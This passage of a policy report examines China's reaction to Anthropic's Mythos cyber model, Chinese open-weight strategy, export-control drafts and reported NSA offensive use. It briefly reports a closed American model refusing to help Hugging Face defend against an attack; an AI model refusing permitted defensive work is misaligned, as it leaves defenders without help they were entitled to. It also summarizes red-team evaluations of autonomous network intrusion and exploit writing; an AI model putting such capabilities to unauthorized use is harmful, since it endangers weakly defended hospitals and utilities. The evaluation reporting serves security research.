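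In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Singapore's national AI program and the city government of Rio de Janeiro both built on Qwen. According to Lawfare, Rio published its model two days after Washington restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had released GLM-5.2 the day before Rio's release and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. Lawfare treats both releases as replies to the American order. Models take longer than two days to build, so the order affected at most the timing and advertising of these releases.

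China benefits from supporting open models. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that publishing weights makes up for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. When a developer publishes a model, customers can run it on their own machines and programmers elsewhere improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to it. They need the help because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run the model offline on classified data without worrying that a foreign supplier will cut them off.

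Chinese AI companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. Zhipu kept its best model closed in 2024 but decided to open its models after DeepSeek became famous by publishing one. Li Zixuan, a Zhipu product director, explained that Americans would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to offer open models to enter their market. Heads of Chinese AI labs told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that the government had not pressured them to close their models (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Much of what The Next Web calls China's position therefore consists of business decisions that Beijing has found useful.

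### The Shanghai conference and WAICO

Beijing followed these decisions with diplomacy in July. On July 16, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan joined, but no major Western democracy did. The next day Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in the same city, giving its keynote for the first time. He offered people from developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, and promised cooperation centers with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

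Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to lend to developing countries. The bank had to raise and lend money, while WAICO mainly offers access to models that anyone can already download. China spends very little and gets an institution in which it will have a large say over technical standards.

In a June article written with Xu Lei, the Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin openly argued that countries which adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the standards and rules that come with them. Zhang called this "using technology to carry rules". Zhang is an academic and was not announcing policy, but the reasoning is sound. The training places probably help in the same way, because an engineer who learns on Qwen is likely to keep building with it.

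The offer can still be useful to the countries that accept it. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, thought China was competing with the United Nations' efforts on AI, but noted that WAICO's program of training, data and computing closely matched what the UN was proposing for the same countries.

### Whether the two positions conflict

Fearing a closed foreign model is consistent with promoting open ones. Chinese legal scholars argue that a country that relies on a foreign closed model hands critical systems to a black box that its owner can switch off. Washington's order in June took Mythos offline even for Americans. An official who fears what Anthropic or Washington might do with Mythos has one more reason to want models that nobody can withdraw.

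The complaint about access is also consistent with China's support for open AI, since a government that argues for sharing AI will naturally object to being left out. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), listed access to technology and the easing of export controls as what China truly cares about in its AI talks with Washington. Bloomberg's sources reported a question about "normal purposes", which a customer can pursue through a hosted service. They did not report that officials wanted Anthropic to publish Mythos's weights.

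Beijing, however, puts conditions on its own openness to foreign companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) describes China's rules for AI services operating in the country as unusually well developed, above all on political censorship. Anthropic would presumably have to make Claude follow those rules before offering it to the Chinese public. Anthropic has never tried to offer it there, so Beijing has not had to decide whether to allow the product it complains about being denied.

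A more damaging charge is that China favors openness only where it is behind. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao language models closed. Alibaba sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, although it published its largest model again with Qwen 3.8. Solar power offers better evidence, because Chinese companies lead the world in it. A draft revision of China's export control catalogue, published on October 16, would ban or restrict the export of 12 more solar technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an unnamed solar executive as saying that the strategy was to open up mature technologies while "precisely safeguarding advanced ones". If Chinese AI pulled clearly ahead, Beijing would probably treat it the same way.

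China has not yet had to decide whether to give away a model that is better than anything its rivals have. The closest case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which led at one kind of programming. Moonshot published the model's weights as promised, but K3 still trailed the best American models overall.

Xi's defenders can point out that the policy predates WAICO. Webster traces Xi's phrase about "open source and openness" to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same report as Graylin, sees a long-term commitment that grew out of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies from 2018. This history doesn't show what Beijing would do with a lead in AI, since China was behind in 2017 as well.

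### China's own restrictions

Chinese scholars have been arguing for years that the state should regulate models by level of risk. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out a version at a roundtable convened in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file it with regulators and could then release it openly.
- Frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
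- Core technology bearing on national security would normally stay closed, or open only in a limited way under strict control.

By late July Yuyuantantian, the account affiliated with state television, was explaining the same logic to a general audience. That gave the idea some official favor, but in August Cheung and Wang still described it as a conversation among scholars and in party media. Another researcher, Huang Li, would go further by barring developers from publishing any model whose parameters could help find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, that would cover almost any model good at programming.

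Reuters reported on July 7 that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. These may be the talks that Bloomberg mentioned in August, though Bloomberg's sources emphasized the models' dangers and Reuters emphasized limiting foreign access.

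The ministry also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to a summary by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). Three weeks later, the same ministry called American accusations of distillation "hegemonic behavior". These positions are compatible because the ministry was disputing the evidence against Chinese companies. But Washington's complaint is harder to dismiss as a pretext if Beijing was considering prison terms for the same conduct.

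The October draft formally proposed some of this. It covers 23 AI technologies and would prohibit exports of core models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of these two abilities.

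The ministry publicly explained that it wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves and so threaten critical infrastructure and national security, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This is the closest that a named Chinese ministry has come to expressing the fear that Bloomberg's sources described. But the ministry was discussing Chinese technology leaving the country, and it did not accuse Anthropic or the United States of anything.

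The draft also makes Beijing's complaint about Claude look more consistent than The Next Web suggested. The draft exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. A company in Ohio could therefore keep using a hosted Chinese model, while a company in Shenzhen is not allowed to use even Fable 5. The ministry also said that the draft was not aimed at any particular country, whereas Anthropic's policy excludes China.

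The draft's top tier, however, would withhold certain technology from all foreigners regardless of its intended use, much as Lutnick's June order did. Graylin had warned in the summer that Beijing might adopt the kind of restriction it condemns, and Beijing has now proposed one.

The rules' effect on open models is less clear. Technology that is already public falls outside the rules, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licenses. But the effect depends mainly on whether a developer could exempt a restricted model by publishing it, and the published accounts of the draft don't cover this. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available to download within a week of the announcement.

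### ByteDance's rival to Mythos

Three days after Bloomberg's article, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) repeats their comparison of its size with that of Mythos. *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, puts Mythos 5 at about eight trillion parameters without citing a source.

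Within a week, Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) called the project a model "rivaling" Mythos, which goes too far. More parameters usually help, but a model's ability also depends on its data and on how its developer trains it after the initial training. None of these reports mentions hacking.

The project may also have been less advanced than the Financial Times suggested. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026), published the day before by the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reported that ByteDance was still discussing whether to train a model of more than five trillion parameters and might never release one. One person close to the team compared the plan to a gamble. ByteDance had fallen behind Zhipu and Moonshot in programming and hoped to overtake them with a model several times larger.

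ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the team in late July that he opposed distillation because copying Claude's abilities would help them approach it but rarely surpass it. The company's chief executive, Liang Rubo, admitted to staff in August that Doubao was not outstanding at programming, and used Anthropic's Claude Code as an example. Large Chinese companies evidently compare themselves with products they are not allowed to buy, so Beijing's complaint is partly commercial.

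The large model does not seem to have appeared by early December. In November, 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* described a new paper by ByteDance researcher Zeng Yan as the company's roadmap to 10 trillion parameters, which suggests that the model was still to come. ByteDance released its last major language model, Doubao 2.1, in June, and the successor planned for August was more than three months late, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*. The model's absence is not evidence that the larger project has failed, because the Financial Times' sources expected the first stage of training alone to take three to six months, so it could run until February even if nothing went wrong.

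No release terms have been reported either. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so it would probably sell this one as a hosted service too. China's best-known attempt to match Mythos would then also be closed, and a Chinese hospital or a Kenyan start-up using it would depend on ByteDance much as Anthropic's customers depend on Anthropic.

### Who should have the strongest models

Some people in Chinese AI object to Anthropic's position on principle. In September, Irene Zhang's ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* covered an argument by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu against leaving the strongest AI to Anthropic. The argument has force outside China too, because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, is subject to American law, and has said it wants the United States and its allies to stay well ahead.

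But this is an argument for having more than one developer at the frontier, not for publishing model weights. A closed model from ByteDance would end Anthropic's lead just as well as an open one from DeepSeek. DeepSeek also has an interest in the matter, since it plans to keep publishing its models and raised 50 billion yuan this year from investors that included the Chinese government. People who worry about one company holding too much power may not find a partly state-owned competitor very reassuring.

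The main objection to open release is that attackers get the model along with everyone else. A developer can't recall published weights, whereas Anthropic can at least close an attacker's account. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The joint British and American test in July found that K3's safeguards were weak even before anyone had tampered with them.

China would be exposed to this too. Trivium China (2026) pointed out that if a Chinese company published a model as capable as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. Others could use it against third countries, which would blame Beijing. A Chinese official who fears Mythos therefore has good reason to fear an open Chinese equivalent, and perhaps to fear it more, because Anthropic at least vets its customers.

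In July, a senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang the usual reply that few people have the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models of its own. This is a reasonable defense of publishing K3, but it would be a poor defense of publishing something like Mythos, because a criminal group could rent enough hardware to break into one badly protected hospital, even if it could not threaten China as a whole.

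Webster makes a stronger case for patience. Attackers need skill as well as a model, and Anthropic's findings came from security experts using a new model and a great deal of computing power. Defenders benefit from open models too. In July Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during an attack involving an OpenAI model, after a closed American model had refused to help. Webster also suggests that Chinese officials may be relying on China's lag in AI. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, the Americans will probably run into any new danger first, and Beijing will have some time to stop the next release. That plan works only while China is behind and American companies disclose what they find.

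## Whether Mythos could be used against China

Bloomberg's sources said that officials in Beijing thought Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon. Published tests support the view that it has this ability, at least against networks that nobody is actively defending. By mid-August, unnamed US officials were also saying that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. None of these accounts identifies a Chinese network that anyone has used Mythos to break into.

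### What the tests measured

Britain's AI Security Institute began its April test of Mythos Preview with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Such puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, and divided the attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

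Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the site's ordinary computer systems, so the test showed little about how it would handle the equipment itself. In May the institute tried a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI identifies this as the version Anthropic had given Project Glasswing's members in April, so the institute's first results understated how capable those members' model was.

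Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because no security staff were watching, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The tests suggest that the model could threaten a county hospital in China, but they provide little evidence about whether it could break into the army's command network.

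In June, US senator Mark Warner said that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos had got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defense editor later cited a US official as saying that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) explains that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorized testers attack their own organization's systems to find weaknesses. Getting into even a few classified systems would be impressive, but nobody has published how many the testers entered or how much help the model had.

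Anthropic's own tests focused on writing exploits. Cheng and colleagues reported results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Each model received a vulnerable version of the program and the patch that fixed the flaw, and had to produce an attack. In 21 of the 41 cases, Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code it chose. No other model did this in any case under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, had previously discussed an approach the model used with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

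A larger benchmark, ExploitGym, uses 898 known flaws in widely used software, including Linux. Given two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 as intended, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The testers had switched off some standard protections, which made the task easier than a real attack. But the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the exploitable ones.

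### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend held, a typical leading model would match Mythos Preview's April level around November 2026.

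Some skeptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributed this view partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which the best models were already scoring near the maximum. One such benchmark is CyberGym, which asks models to crash programs with known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so the two look fairly close. On the harder ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times as often.

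Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving Glasswing's members up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. The security start-up AISLE said that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw when shown the relevant code is easier than finding it in a large program.

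The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this work probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

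A Chinese company that wants to check its own software mainly needs to find flaws, and existing models, including open ones, are already good at that. An attacker also has to exploit the flaws, which is where Mythos made its clearest advance. The public tests therefore support Beijing's fear of attack better than the complaint that Chinese companies cannot defend themselves without Mythos.

Later models have improved further. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. In the security company Irregular's test of complete, multi-stage attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. In the joint British and American test in July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in the institute's April test.

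### Which US agencies have had it

Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Some agencies were soon using it. On April 19, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA had access. One source said the NSA was among the Glasswing members that Anthropic had not named. Axios did not know how the agency was using the model. Most other members were checking their own systems, but the NSA both protects American military networks and spies on foreign ones.

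Two days later, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defense, which helps protect banks and power plants, did not have the model. The Commerce Department's testing center was reportedly evaluating it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. CISA's lack of access would have looked bad from Beijing, though it may reflect disorganization more than any preference for attack, since the agency had lost more than a third of its staff under Trump.

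In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Its sources expected the model to help with "infiltrating the networks of nations such as China or Iran", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026). *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the remark about China and Iran to two sources. The sources did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model and showed analysts how to use it. As of June 6, neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

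The report came out two months before Bloomberg's article. Officials in Beijing had reason to worry about Mythos even without secret intelligence, because a leading Western newspaper had already named China as a likely target.

Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched it off to comply with Lutnick's order. A person familiar with the matter told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. Mythos is not a very dependable hacking tool if the Commerce Department can accidentally cut off the NSA's access, though this interruption seems to have been short.

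The New York Times gave the fullest account in mid-August, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Current and former officials said that agencies were testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The NSA had permission to use versions of it on an "experimental" basis to test American military defenses and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

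This is the best public evidence for Beijing's fear, but the article does not specify how the NSA was looking for weaknesses. It may have examined a copy of the software that a Chinese network runs, which affects nobody, or probed the network itself, which is much closer to an attack. Some of the officials also had a reason to make Mythos sound indispensable. The Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and one recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

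People outside government could also use Mythos. In April, unauthorized people got into it through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. The summary describes no resulting harm, but the incident suggests that Anthropic's vetting could fail, which matters to a Chinese official who fears criminals as well as the NSA.

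### What Anthropic's terms forbid

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models however it liked, but the restrictions it insisted on were narrow and would probably give China little protection. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quoting a federal appeals court, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work and kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans."

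Neither prohibition covers hacking a Chinese ministry, and the second protects only Americans. Glasswing's stricter terms limit members to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic has not explained how the NSA's reported offensive work fits with them. The agency may have had a separate agreement. Nothing Anthropic has said in the dispute suggests that it objects to American agencies spying on China.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to demand the right to "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei three days to agree, and Amodei refused. Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

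Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts. A judge in San Francisco blocked the ban on March 27 while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, later called the government's written justification "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

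The government did better in Washington, where Anthropic was contesting a designation under a separate procurement law. The appeals court declined to suspend the designation in the spring, and on September 25 it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request, because it had overturned several rulings in favor of the executive since 2018.

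The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so its use of Mythos is hard to reconcile with the department's position in court. Pentagon officials told the New York Times that they had replaced Claude in nearly all the military systems that had used it, including one that suggests targets for airstrikes. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's software from weapons and control systems by September 1, then told them within a month that they could wait. The NSA kept Mythos throughout, apart from the partial interruption in June. Anthropic therefore lost much of its military work in the feud but stayed involved in the kind that Beijing reportedly feared most.

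Anthropic could still refuse to help with a particular operation, but China would be relying on the restraint of a company whose chief executive calls the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat among authoritarian governments.

### Three flaws at one power company

The IDC analysts who complained about Glasswing in April were worried about defense. How much Chinese companies lose by being left out depends on which software has the flaw and what whoever finds it does next. An imaginary power company in Sichuan, for example, might run Linux on its servers and use a control-room program from a Chinese supplier that sells only in China.

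Suppose a Glasswing member finds a flaw in Linux on March 1, the maintainers release a patch on April 15, and the power company installs it on May 15. Until April 15, only the finder and the maintainers know about the flaw, and they have good reason to keep it secret. Once the patch is out, the company can install it for free, even if it has never used Mythos.

But attackers can also compare the patched code with the old code to find the flaw, then write an exploit for machines that have not been updated. ExploitBench gives a model much the same starting point, a vulnerable program and its patch, and Mythos Preview succeeded in half the cases. The company is therefore most at risk in the month after the patch comes out. It can shorten that period by installing patches faster, which requires better administration but no permission from Anthropic.

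The control-room program is a bigger problem. Its supplier is not in Glasswing, and an American company that doesn't use the program has no reason to check it. The supplier could search for flaws with a Chinese model, and might do quite well, since older models were already good at this. But if it misses one, nobody else is likely to find and report it, and a foreign intelligence agency that wanted to get into Chinese power stations would have a strong reason to look for flaws.

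The public tests are a weaker guide to how well Mythos would do here, because many of them used famous open-source programs, whose code the model could read and had probably seen in training. An agency attacking an obscure Chinese program would first have to obtain a copy, and might have to work without the source code. That would slow it down, although intelligence agencies have long experience with both problems.

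If an American agency finds a flaw in Linux and tells nobody, it can use the flaw against the Sichuan company, but it also leaves American hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it. Mythos has made such a discovery more likely, so a secret flaw in popular software is less likely to stay secret or useful for long. WinBuzzer reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and any of them could have been one that an agency was hoping to keep secret.

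If the flaw is in the Chinese control-room program, the United States risks almost nothing by keeping it secret, because no American company uses the program. The agency would have every reason to do so, and few other people would be looking for the flaw. China is therefore most exposed through software used only there, which Glasswing does almost nothing to protect.

China's government also gets early notice of software flaws. Since 2021 it has required software makers to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. A patch often takes weeks, so the ministry, and the intelligence services that see its reports, can know about a flaw long before most users can protect themselves. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for the US Congress, cited mandatory reporting as an example of China following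 different rules from the United States.

If the Sichuan company's supplier finds the control-room flaw itself, the rule could help, because the ministry could warn other power companies that use the program. But if the supplier finds a flaw in a product it also sells abroad, Chinese intelligence could use the information against foreign customers before the flaw is fixed. Beijing therefore has much the same choice as Washington between repairing a flaw and exploiting it.

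The Chinese rule is compulsory and sends reports of flaws to the state, while Glasswing is voluntary and consists mostly of private companies, although the NSA was reportedly a member. If the rule also binds foreign companies that sell in China, some Glasswing members may have had to tell the ministry about flaws that Mythos found in their products. No such report has become public. The rule weakens any Chinese complaint that only the other side learns about flaws early, though it doesn't reduce the danger from Mythos.

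### Reasons for Beijing to worry less

The United States and China were both breaking into foreign networks long before Mythos existed. CSIS noted that the first part of the Trump administration's cyber strategy stresses deterrence through offensive operations, and in May Trump acknowledged American hacking of China. The NSA's best hackers could presumably already write exploits as good as the model's. China's most important military and government networks have faced such people for years, so Mythos may not add much to the danger there.

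Mythos matters more for targets that weren't worth an expert's time. Skilled hackers are scarce, but an agency can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. It might have ignored a provincial water utility when breaking in took a specialist several days, but attack it if a model can do most of the work overnight. These targets also probably resemble the weakly defended networks that Mythos has proved able to take over. Chinese officials responsible for local hospitals and utilities therefore have more new reason to worry than those who guard military secrets.

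Rival models are also reducing Anthropic's advantage, as the company predicted. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* noted that other leading AI companies had announced models with similar abilities. American experts told the New York Times that China was perhaps six months behind or less, although in July Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits on the Chrome test. Once Chinese developers catch up, Chinese companies can check their software with a comparable model, and Washington will have to worry about the same kind of attack.

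That would remove much of the American advantage, but China would still be in danger, because a model that Chinese hospitals can use will also be available to some of the criminals who attack them. Fear of Mythos in particular should therefore fade over the next year or so, but fear of what such models can do probably shouldn't.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had observed, CyberScoop reported. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute recommended that organizations install updates, control who can log in and keep proper records of activity, all of which a Chinese hospital can do without Anthropic's help.

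But the British agency could only judge attacks that someone had noticed. An intelligence service with Mythos would try hard to stay hidden, and might use a flaw that had no patch. Good security practice could still limit how far the intruder got, but it offers less protection against the NSA than against a criminal gang.

American officials have also encouraged the fear. CIA director John Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to describe AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons." That is an exaggeration judging by the tests of Mythos, which show that it can take over badly defended computer networks. But a Chinese planner would be negligent to ignore such a statement from the head of a rival's spy agency.

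The New York Times also reported that some Chinese officials were privately talking about forms of arms control for AI, though nobody knew how it might work. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who once worked on the National Security Council, said that China refused to engage on nuclear arms control and missile defense but seemed more interested in limits on AI. He thought Chinese officials recognized a gap in ability that might favor the United States. The report supports Bloomberg's account of Chinese worries and relies partly on a named specialist, although Medeiros was giving an American reading of Chinese motives. If he is right, Beijing may be interested in limits only as long as it believes it is behind.

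## August and September 2026: public criticism and preparations for the summit

In the seven weeks between Bloomberg's report and the summit, Chinese state media and an account close to the government repeatedly criticized Anthropic, while the ministries mostly made general remarks. The critics attacked the company's handling of data, its commercial motives and its hostility to China. None of the known public statements repeated the private fear that somebody could use Mythos as a weapon.

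### The measures of August 5

The day after Bloomberg's article appeared, China's Commerce Ministry put several American organizations on its countermeasures list, which bars anyone in China from trading or cooperating with them. Fortune counted six organizations, while the law firm CMS counted seven in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). CMS described them as technology companies and a nongovernmental organization but did not name them.

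Anthropic and OpenAI were probably not among the "technology companies" on the list, though a less famous AI company may have been. The ministry had presented its measures as a reply to an American ban on Chinese drones and a forced-labor blacklist, and Anthropic had nothing to do with either. Listing Anthropic or OpenAI would also have been major news, and the Associated Press mentioned no such listing in its September 14 article on Beijing's quarrel with Anthropic, carried by ABC7 Los Angeles.

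A listing would not have cost Anthropic any sales, but the ban on cooperation might have made it risky for a Chinese researcher even to approach the company's staff at a conference, as one did in Singapore in April. Beijing would have closed one of its few channels to Anthropic just when it wanted to talk about AI.

The ministry also tightened licensing for exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States. Exporters now face a closer review of each case and can't use simplified licenses. The measure isn't a ban, but American buyers may wait much longer for parts.

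In a third measure that day, one closer to the worries about AI, the ministry opened a national security investigation into imported printers and photocopiers that run on software developed abroad. CMS says China had never used such an investigation in foreign trade before, and expects it to take up to a year. A modern office copier can store or transmit an image of every page, so one danger is that a foreign company could read Chinese documents. Wu Xinbo had just made a similar argument to Bloomberg about American AI companies and their customers' data. Beijing was evidently willing to act publicly on that kind of worry, but it could not open a similar investigation into Claude because China did not import it.

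### Yuyuantantian's conditions for talks

On Sunday, August 30, Yuyuantantian accused Claude of covert monitoring and of overstepping limits on user data. According to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, it also said that before any "substantive" discussions in the coming AI talks, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as, presumably, Chinese companies.

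The accusation has some basis, because Anthropic openly monitors how people use its models. But nobody seems to have produced evidence that any of the monitoring was covert.

The condition also reflected a real difference in regulation between the two countries. China requires its developers to follow detailed rules on AI services, while the United States has no federal AI law. The tests that Anthropic had promised American agencies in June were part of a settlement that covered only that company. But the Chinese rules deal largely with political censorship, which no American government could impose. A developer can follow them and still release a model that helps criminals, and Kimi K3 lacked strong safeguards against hacking.

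If the condition required a new law, Washington could not have met it by September 24. But Yuyuantantian is not a ministry, and the word "substantive" left Beijing free to hold a first meeting anyway. The two sides could describe their positions there, and China could say that the real discussion had yet to start.

Equal rules would do little about the fear Bloomberg's sources had described. An audit might address Wu's worry by showing whether Anthropic passes customers' files to the government. It would not stop the NSA from using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, because an American auditor would probably treat that as authorized work. If officials in Beijing were mainly afraid of an American attack, they would need a promise from Washington about its own conduct, but Yuyuantantian's published condition covered only companies.

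### Security threats and competition

Yuyuantantian also called for "a clear distinction" between genuine security threats and technological competition, and insisted that all participants draw it jointly. Under that rule, the United States would have to persuade China before treating chip sales to China, or a Chinese bank's use of Claude, as a security problem. No government gives a rival that kind of veto, including China, which opened the printer investigation on its own authority.

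The distinction is still useful. Xie Hui, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, a state think tank, developed it a month later in *中国AI威胁论* (谢, 2026), an essay on the "China AI threat". Xie accepted that military AI carries serious risks, but argued that a technology with potential military uses is not yet a weapon, and that owning a weapon doesn't prove an intent to attack. In Xie's view, people who treat Chinese research as a threat and similar American research as innovation are judging a technology by who owns it, when they should judge it by how it is used.

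By Xie's standard, Mythos's ability to attack Chinese networks wouldn't alone make it a threat to China, which weakens the case for Beijing's reported fear as well. The reports about the NSA make that fear more reasonable because they concern use. Xie cited Anthropic's broad cooperation with American security agencies as an example of the double standard, but didn't accuse the company of attacking anyone.

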